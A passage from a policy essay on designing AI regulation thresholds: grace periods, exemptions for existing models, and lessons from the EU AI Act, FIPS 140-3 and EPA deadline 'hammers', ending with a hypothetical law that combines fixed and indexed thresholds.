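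The same thing happened with high-risk AI systems, on a larger scale. According to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities made compliance a heavier burden than expected. Parliament and the Council postponed the duties by 16 months for one group of systems and by a year for the other. The Commission had proposed starting the transition period only when the standards were ready, with a final date for the duties to apply in case they never were, but the legislators chose fixed dates.

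A time-horizon law could have the same problem if it takes effect before anyone has built a test long enough for its threshold. Counting the lead time from the test's publication would solve this, but the law would also need a final date, like the one the Commission proposed, so that a late test could not delay it indefinitely.

Providers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Omnibus did not change this date. The extra two years help providers meet duties that concern past work, such as documenting how they trained a model and what data they used. In its guidelines, the Commission doesn't expect providers to retrain old models if that is impossible, or to recover information about the data if doing so would be a disproportionate burden.

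A two-year grace period makes sense for records but would be hard to defend for safety tests. A test needs only the model, so a provider can test an old model as quickly as a new one.

The Omnibus allows much less time for a simpler duty, marking AI-generated images, sound, video and text as artificial. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had to comply by 2 December, four months later. Developers can add these marks to an existing service without retraining its model.

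American states have also chosen different delays. California's SB 53, signed at the end of September 2025, took effect three months later, which was feasible because it mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. New York signed the RAISE Act that December but set its start for January 2027, giving the state a year to set up an oversight office. Illinois's SB 315 does not require independent audits until 2028. Some delay is reasonable because few organisations can yet audit a frontier developer, but what else developers must do in the meantime matters.

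### Exempting models already in use

The usual argument for grandfathering is that developers built these models under the old rules and customers rely on them. With AI, there is also the argument that an exempt model soon falls behind the frontier. If the best time horizon doubles every four months (d = 4), a model that leads on the exemption date will have an eighth of the best time horizon a year later. At d = 7, it will have about a third. If the law is meant to supervise the most advanced models, exempting older ones does little damage, and the exemption matters less over time even if nobody repeals it.

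The argument doesn't work for a risk-based threshold, because an exempt model stays as capable as it was.

Whether the exemption can be reversed depends on how the developer released the model. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can add safeguards later or switch the model off, but nobody can recall published weights. Anyone who downloaded DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, or who gets a copy from someone who did, can keep running it whatever its developer or a regulator decides. A legislature could require hosting sites to take a model down, which would slow its spread but not remove existing copies.

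For open models, the law therefore has to take effect before release, and it should leave a margin for later tools that extend a model's time horizon. With a threshold of 40 hours and a margin for one doubling, a developer would need clearance to publish the weights of any model with a time horizon above 20 hours. The same developer could offer a closed 30-hour model without clearance, because it could withdraw the model if new tools took it past 40 hours. Some developers would object that this puts open models at a disadvantage. It does, but the rules differ because published weights cannot be withdrawn.

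When new tools take a downloaded model past the threshold, the law could put the duty on whoever combined the tools and the model and offers the result to others. That would cover a company selling an agent based on an old open model, but not a person running the same agent at home. A regulator would rarely find out about home use.

### When a modified model counts as new

An exemption for existing models also needs a rule for when a model loses it. The amended AI Act applies to high-risk systems already in use only after "significant changes in their designs", but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

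A rule that exempts existing products until they are significantly changed gives their owners a reason to avoid changes. The US Clean Air Act requires modern pollution controls on older power plants only after a major modification. Owners kept some of these plants running for decades and fought the government in court over whether expensive projects were routine maintenance. The incentive is probably weaker for AI models, which lose most of their commercial value within a year or two. But the rule could still discourage a developer from improving an exempt model's safeguards if the improvement might count as a significant change.

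Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so another company would have to use more than about 1.1 × 10^24 operations modifying it to become the provider of a new model.

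That rule is clear but a poor guide to capability. DeepSeek has reported that turning V3 into R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million that V3 itself took. If another company had done this work, the guidelines would not have made that company the provider of a new model, even though R1 was one of the strongest reasoning models of its day.

The guidelines are more generous when a provider modifies its own model. They treat everything the provider does after the main training run, even after release, as part of the same model's life. This is meant to keep the provider responsible for later versions without making it start again with each update. On a literal reading, though, a model on the market in July 2025 could also keep its August 2027 deadline through two years of further training by its provider.

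A time-horizon law could tie the exemption to the model's score instead. Suppose a model with a time horizon of 50 hours is exempt from a 40-hour threshold. It could keep the exemption until some version of it, tested with the tools its developer sells at the time, reaches 100 hours. Random measurement error would seldom produce a doubling. Each new version has to be compared with the version that first received the exemption, not the one just before it, because ten updates that each add 10% raise the time horizon 2.6-fold, though no single update doubles it.

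### Releasing early, and lowering the threshold

If a law exempts models that are on the market by a certain date, developers may rush to release models before then. A company that planned to launch a model with a 50-hour time horizon in March could launch it the previous December with less testing, and the law would have made that release less safe.

There is little sign that companies rushed to release models in Europe before the cutoff. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cutoff for getting two more years to comply. Companies had limited reason to hurry, because the Commission couldn't impose fines until August 2026 and the duties were much lighter than a licence requirement or a ban. A stricter law would give them more reason to rush.

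The simplest way to keep developers from rushing out models to qualify for an exemption is to exempt only models released before the bill became public. Giving older models extra time to comply, instead of a permanent exemption, also helps because releasing a model early then only delays compliance.

The opposite problem arises when an agency lowers a threshold from 40 hours to 20, perhaps because researchers have shown that a 20-hour model can do more harm than previously thought. A 30-hour model that a company lawfully released last year is now above the threshold. If the duty is to report and test, the agency can allow the company the usual grace period, as it would for any other model that crosses the threshold.

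If models above the threshold need a licence, the agency has to decide whether a company must withdraw a model already on the market while it applies for one. Hospitals or software companies may have built products on the model. American agencies have to consider this kind of reliance when they change a rule, and EU courts protect legitimate expectations unless an overriding public interest justifies a change without a transition. An agency could let existing customers keep using the model and stop the company from taking on new ones. But if new evidence points to a serious danger, use by existing customers is just as dangerous as use by new ones, and the agency would need the power to order an immediate withdrawal.

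### Replacing FIPS 140-2

A new test can disrupt existing products even if the required level of performance hardly changes. The United States and Canada have spent more than seven years on such a change, replacing FIPS 140-2 with FIPS 140-3 as the standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data in other products. Federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information need modules tested by an accredited laboratory and approved by the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), a joint US–Canadian body.

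The dates come from NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, the official schedule.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | The Secretary of Commerce approves FIPS 140-3 |
| September 2020 | CMVP begins to accept modules for approval under the new standard |
| September 2021 | CMVP stops accepting most new modules under the old standard |
| April 2022 | The last exceptions end |
| September 2026 | All remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates move to a "Historical" list |

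For a year, manufacturers could choose either standard. After September 2021, exceptions were limited to manufacturers that had a laboratory contract before 15 June, so nobody could gain time by signing one at the last minute. Certificates stayed active for up to five years, which let products approved near the end of the overlap stay in use for a normal lifetime.

According to CMVP, agencies may keep using old modules after the final cut-off on 21 September 2026, but only in existing systems. CMVP has a separate category, "Revoked", for modules that nobody should trust. Regulators can therefore treat an outdated certificate differently from a dangerous product.

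Products still in testing on the cut-off date needed their own rule. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Use of Historical Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-2 Cryptographic Modules* (2026) covers voting machines whose cryptographic modules were active when development began but became historical before certification was complete. Manufacturers can't get an old module approved again, and the commission considers it unreasonable to expect them to replace it during certification. It therefore reviews such machines case by case if they are submitted before 1 January 2027, and the manufacturer must justify its choice and show that the encryption still meets current guidance. After that date, the commission accepts only machines with active modules.

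Even with this long transition, many modules were still awaiting approval two months before the cut-off. In July 2026, FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, counted 285 modules under review and another 234 in laboratory testing. It told cloud companies whose new module was still waiting that they could switch to a different, approved one. Otherwise, they could keep the old module or adopt the new one before its approval, recording either decision as an open vulnerability.

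Most of the delay can be time spent waiting for a review to begin. Sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* tracks an Intel module that spent 341 days on the official list of modules in process, 250 of them before its review began. This is a single case, but it suggests that adding reviewers would help more than lengthening the lead time.

A time-horizon law could follow the same sequence but would have to move much faster. At d = 4, time horizons would double more than 22 times in the seven and a half years from approval to cut-off. Even a one-year overlap between two task suites would allow eightfold growth, and the old suite might stop giving reliable scores for the best models long before the overlap ended. A three-month overlap would be more realistic, with an exception for tests already under way.

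Continued use of old test results also has to be more limited for AI models than for encryption modules. NIST describes the technical differences between the two encryption standards as mostly minor, so an old certificate is still good evidence about a module. An old time-horizon score is equally informative if it is far from the threshold. Under a 40-hour rule, a model that scored 6 hours on the previous suite hardly needs another test, but one that scored 30 does, because the new tasks could easily put it above the threshold. Only models within a factor of two or three of the threshold would need retesting, which would also keep the testing queue short.

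### How much time each duty needs

AI companies can meet short deadlines for some duties, although they may object that such deadlines make compliance impossible. A notice, for example, needs the model's name, a test score and a contact, which a company can send in days. Legislatures already set similar deadlines for more difficult reports. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the RAISE Act allows 72 hours.

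Tests take longer. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a time horizon, so a month is a reasonable deadline if the evaluator is available. A deeper investigation takes months. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, during which the frontier would have grown about 1.5-fold at d = 4. The objection to a short deadline is sound for an independent audit of a company's security and safety practices, especially the first one.

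Giving the company a year after a model crosses the threshold would answer the objection but defeat much of the audit's purpose. If time horizons double every four months (d = 4), the model would have an eighth of the frontier's time horizon when the auditors finished, and the company might already have withdrawn it. An audit of the company's practices avoids this, because the practices apply to each new model and the auditors can start before the next one exists. A lower trigger could mark when the company should hire the auditors. If the audit duty begins at 40 hours and the company needs nine months to prepare, the trigger would be about 8 hours at d = 4 and about 16 hours at d = 7.

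A ban on releasing models above the threshold needs no grace period, since a company can comply by not releasing. A company halfway through an expensive training run would lose money, which may justify a longer lead time or compensation, but it could still comply. A requirement to obtain a licence before release needs no grace period for the same reason. The important deadline there is the regulator's deadline for deciding on the application, because the developer has to wait for the decision.

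The number of evaluators may limit the law more than the deadlines do. Kumar and Manning's compute forecast suggests that about 15 new models a year could be within a factor of ten of the frontier. If each needed eleven weeks of work, that would keep more than three teams busy all year. A regulator with one team could finish fewer than five a year, so the queue would grow by about ten models a year. The law would then have to specify whether a developer that applied on time may release its model while it waits. It could safely allow this under a duty to report, but would have to forbid it under a licence for dangerous capabilities, and the regulator would then need enough staff to keep the wait tolerable.

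## Combining a fixed value, an index and agency revision

A fixed threshold goes out of date, and a pegged one stops covering older models that are still dangerous. A schedule may rise at the wrong rate, and an agency may never use its power to revise. But legislators can combine parts of these designs so that one takes over where another fails. The five main devices for this are separate thresholds for separate purposes, a default value, bounds on revision, reviews triggered by an event, and expiry dates.

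### How each device helps

If a law sets separate thresholds, the risk-based one can stay fixed while the frontier-based one moves. Suppose developers need a licence for any model with a time horizon above 167 hours and must report on any model with at least half the frontier's time horizon. Once the frontier reaches 1,000 hours, the reporting threshold is 500 hours. The developer of a 200-hour model then no longer has to report on it, because it is no longer among the most advanced, but still needs a licence, because the model's capabilities haven't changed.

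A default value is a number in the statute that applies until the agency replaces it, as 10^26 operations would have done under California's SB 1047. If the agency misses its deadline or loses in court, the law still has a working threshold. If the default is lenient, companies benefit from slowing the agency down, but if it is strict, they have a reason to help the agency finish.

Bounds limit how far the agency may move the number. A statute might let the agency set the reporting threshold anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of the frontier. This would prevent an agency close to the industry from exempting everyone but the leader, or a hostile one from covering every start-up. For a risk-based threshold, legislators might prefer a one-way bound that lets the agency lower the number of hours but not raise it. Lipton (2026), in *Statutory Hammers*, recommends one-way limits where Congress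 can agree on them, but thinks Congress may more easily agree on a default that the agency can change in either direction.

An event can trigger a review sooner than a fixed schedule would. If the agency has to act when the frontier reaches half the licensing threshold, it has one doubling left, which is four months at d = 4 and seven at d = 7. A second trigger could start work on longer tasks before the best models exceed what the current task suite can measure. There is little evidence on how agencies respond to such triggers, since the closest precedent, the population rule in the EU's Digital Services Act, has not yet been triggered.

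An expiry date ends a provision unless somebody renews it. Companies that dislike a duty therefore only have to wait for it to expire, while those that benefit from an exemption will press for a decision on renewing it.

### The hazardous-waste hammers of 1984

The best-documented test of strict defaults comes from American waste law. In 1984 Congress, frustrated with how slowly the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was regulating hazardous waste, passed amendments with 76 deadlines. Eight of them had "hammers", consequences that followed automatically if EPA missed the date. For several groups of waste, the consequence was a ban on land disposal. An EPA official wrote in EPA Journal's *The Challenge of Hazardous Waste* (1986) that hammers were typically harsher than EPA's normal requirements, to give industry and others an incentive to help the agency finish the regulations.

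By April 1988, 66 of the deadlines had passed. According to GAO's *New Approach Needed to Manage the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1988), EPA had completed three of the four tasks with hammers and 24 of the 62 without them, including some that it finished late. It issued the rule on solvents and dioxins one day before the deadline and the rule on another group of wastes on the day it was due.

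Under the fourth hammer, some companies' temporary exemptions for particular wastes would expire in November 1986 unless EPA made a final decision on their petitions. EPA decided 147 of the 150 petitions in time, and the exemptions ended for the other three.

Only four tasks had hammers, so the seemingly large difference in completion rates could be due to chance. If hammers had made no difference, at least three of the four would still have been among the 27 completed tasks about 18% of the time. Congress may also have put hammers on the tasks that it and EPA cared about most.

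Comparing two kinds of deadline within the land disposal ban is more informative. EPA had until May 1990 to set treatment standards for wastes already on its list in 1984, after which land disposal of any waste without a standard would be banned, and it met that date. For wastes listed later, it had six months from each listing, but missing the deadline did not trigger a ban. EPA missed these deadlines, according to its own *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*. The Environmental Defense Fund sued, and EPA agreed to a new schedule and issued the remaining rules between 1991 and 1998.

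But the hammers may have caused part of that delay by drawing staff away from other work. EPA's director of solid waste told GAO that she had suspended work on listing several chemicals and that tasks without deadlines had suffered. One such task was cleaning up contamination at operating sites, where EPA estimated that about 2,500 facilities might be leaking. GAO warned that the cleanup could last until 2025. It called the experience with deadlines mixed and would have preferred measurable goals and a long-term strategy.

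The hammers also did not prevent lawsuits. Industry groups challenged the last set of land-disposal standards, arguing, according to the opinion on Justia, that EPA had no authority to require such thorough treatment. A 1992 ruling instead forced EPA to reconsider some standards and address more hazardous substances in the waste. In March 1996 Congress changed the law to let companies dispose of these wastes on land if the wastes were no longer hazardous at the time of disposal. EPA (1996) published its revised standards two weeks later, when the new statute had already made them outdated.

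### What later studies conclude

Ordinary deadlines do little to make agencies act on time. Mastrodimos (2023) counts more than 1,400 that federal agencies missed, and the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* reports that deadlines speed up rulemaking by only a few months on average. *Agency Delay* considers hammers "fairly effective", but cites a case study in which an agency facing them neglected other duties, left decisions to junior staff and arguably had too little time for some scientific questions.

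Congress can also make an agency's proposed rules final if the agency doesn't finish them by a deadline. A 1990 law on food labels did this with a 24-month deadline. *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking* (Magill, 1995) found that this pushed the agency to settle key issues and strengthened its position against both food companies and others in the executive branch. An agency could likewise propose a time-horizon threshold that takes effect on a set date if it hasn't finished the rule by then.

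Lipton argues that defaults now matter mainly because of lawsuits, and compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law on financial regulation. The act's strict mortgage standards would have taken effect automatically if the new consumer agency had missed an eighteen-month deadline. Lenders supplied data, the agency adjusted the rules for small loans, and nobody sued. For debit cards, Congress required fees to be "reasonable and proportional" to costs but set no default cap. The Federal Reserve proposed 12 cents per transaction, then adopted 21 cents plus 0.05% of the payment. Merchants sued twice, and in 2025 a court struck down the rule. The case is on appeal, and without the rule banks would face no cap.

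Two cases are too few to prove the point, and the waste litigation shows that companies may sue even under a strict default. But Lipton is convincing about what remains after a lawsuit. If a court annuls an agency's revised time-horizon threshold, developers still have to follow the statutory number. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal AI centre develop a dynamic, capability-based definition of frontier models. Such a law would need a number that applies until the definition is ready.

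Sylvester (2024) prefers ordinary deadlines that courts enforce. This avoids imposing a crude rule nobody has examined, but somebody has to sue to enforce the deadline, and the court can order the agency to decide but can't tell it what to decide. For a threshold on a quantity that doubles every four to seven months, an automatic default is better, although an agency that likes the default can get it by doing nothing, without having to defend it.

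### An illustrative law over three years

The hypothetical law below shows how a fixed value, an index and agency revision work together. It takes effect when the frontier time horizon is 40 hours, counting both released and unreleased models that an independent evaluator has tested.

- Developers need a licence to release a model with a time horizon above 167 hours. Only the legislature can change this number.
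- Developers must notify the agency of any model above the reporting threshold, give evaluators access to it and report serious incidents. This threshold starts at 20 hours, half the frontier, and doubles every six months unless the agency revises it.
- The agency may set the reporting threshold between a quarter and three quarters of the frontier. If the schedule takes it outside that range, the agency has six months to choose a new value. If it misses the deadline, the scheduled value or half the current frontier applies, whichever is lower.
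- When the frontier reaches half the licensing threshold, about 84 hours, the agency must prepare tests and a licensing procedure. Until they are ready, nobody may release a model above 167 hours.
- The schedule expires after three years. If the legislature has not adopted a new one, the reporting threshold falls to 167 hours.

The first table shows what happens if nobody revises the schedule and the missed-deadline rule is left aside.

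| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | 20 hours | 80 hours | 320 hours | 1,280 hours |
| Frontier at d = 4 | 40 hours | 320 hours | 2,560 hours | 20,480 hours |
| Frontier at d = 7 | 40 hours | 131 hours | 431 hours | 1,413 hours |
| Threshold as a share of the frontier, d = 4 | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |
| Threshold as a share of the frontier, d = 7 | 50% | 61% | 74% | 91% |

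Over the three years, the schedule grows 64-fold, while the frontier grows 512-fold at d = 4 and about 35-fold at d = 7. The next table shows the duties for models of different time horizons under the same schedule. The last column shows the duties just before the schedule expires. A dash means that no such model exists yet at either growth rate.

| Time horizon | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
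|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | Report | None | None | None |
| 100 hours | – | Report | None | None |
| 200 hours | – | Report and licence (exists only at d = 4) | Licence | Licence |
| 400 hours | – | – | Report and licence | Licence |
| 1,300 hours | – | – | Report and licence (exists only at d = 4) | Report and licence |

The reporting threshold rises above the licensing threshold after about 18 months. From then on, models with time horizons between the two thresholds need a licence but not frontier reports.

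The agency's first task is to prepare for licensing. After the trigger, the frontier reaches 84 hours in about four months at d = 4 or seven at d = 7, and 167 hours in about eight or 14 months, respectively. If the agency takes a year from the trigger, nobody can legally release the most capable models for about eight months at d = 4 or five at d = 7. Companies would have a strong reason to help the agency, but they might also persuade the legislature to suspend the rule. An earlier trigger would be safer, since a year is already quick for an American regulation.

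At d = 4, the reporting threshold falls below a quarter of the frontier just after the first year. The agency has until month 18 to set a new value. The frontier is then at about 905 hours, so the agency could choose anything from 226 to 679 hours. If it does nothing, the scheduled 160 hours applies. A company with a 200-hour model would have to report under the scheduled value but would be exempt under any value the agency could lawfully choose, so it has good reason to supply evidence quickly. If the agency still hasn't acted by the end of the third year, the reporting threshold covers models up to 16 months behind the leader, compared with four months at the start.

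At d = 7, the threshold rises too fast instead. It passes three quarters of the frontier after about 25 months, so the agency must act by about month 31. If it doesn't, the threshold drops from about 680 hours to 410 hours and then stays at half the frontier. Without this default, by the end of the third year the law would cover only models within about a month of the leading model.

If the legislature then lets the schedule expire, every model that needs a licence also becomes subject to reporting. This would bring in models up to 28 months behind the frontier at d = 4 and up to 22 months behind at d = 7. The companies that would lose their exemption have a reason to ask for a decision, as with the waste exemptions of 1986.

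The example assumes that evaluators can keep measuring the frontier. At d = 4, they would need a test for a time horizon of 20,480 hours, about ten years of one person's work. If they can't measure the frontier, the schedule still gives a reporting threshold for each date, but nobody can tell whether that threshold is within its bounds. The fixed licensing threshold would stay usable for longer.

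### The price of combining them

This statute is more complex than one with a single number, because it has two thresholds, a doubling time, two bounds, several deadlines and a different consequence for each missed deadline. A large developer can pay lawyers to follow all this, but a small one may not know in which month its duties change.

Each added provision also creates another opportunity for lobbying while legislators write the law and for litigation afterwards. Companies could dispute the frontier score, whether a trigger has been met, and whether the agency decided in time. A dispute over the frontier score alone could affect the bounds, the reporting threshold and when preparations for licensing begin.

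Using the same measurement for several duties also means that one error can affect more than one of them. If the evaluator's scores were all too low by a factor of 2.3, as the November 2026 reanalysis found possible, preparations for licensing should already have begun when the law takes effect. At d = 4, models would actually reach 167 hours after about three and a half months instead of eight. The reporting threshold would be nearly unaffected at first because it starts as a share of the frontier. Legislators could reduce the danger by letting other evidence, such as a test of cyberattack skills, also trigger the licence requirement.

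### A threshold based on spending

A simpler law would regulate large developers regardless of how their models score. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) includes sample wording that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The dollar amount is illustrative.

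The best argument for applying the law to the company is that many of the dangers involve the company as a whole. A spy could steal a training method, an employee could sabotage the systems that monitor safety, or a developer could combine many small models into a system more dangerous than any one of them. A test of one model would miss all of these. If the law applies to the company, the regulator can examine its security, staff checks and internal use of AI before anyone agrees on which capabilities are dangerous.

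Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that a threshold based on dangerous properties gives developers a reason not to look for them. A spending threshold removes this incentive, because a bad test result doesn't change who is covered. It also exempts small companies and probably needs fewer updates, since companies' budgets change more slowly than their models. If a company spends $250 million a year and doubles its spending every year, it reaches $1 billion in two years. That is a fourfold increase, while over the same period the frontier time horizon grows 64-fold at d = 4 or 11-fold at d = 7.

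A spending rule would cause disputes too. Accountants would have to separate advanced AI research from other work, and a company might split its spending among affiliates. The rule could miss a small team that builds a dangerous agent from a downloaded model. It might also miss an efficient developer like DeepSeek, although the low cost reported for V3 covers only the final training run and excludes much of the company's research spending.

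A spending threshold, combined with a power to designate smaller developers, is probably the better choice for reporting and audits. In the illustrative law, it could replace the reporting threshold along with its schedule, bounds and expiry date. It couldn't replace the licensing threshold, because a company's budget doesn't show which of its models is too dangerous to release.
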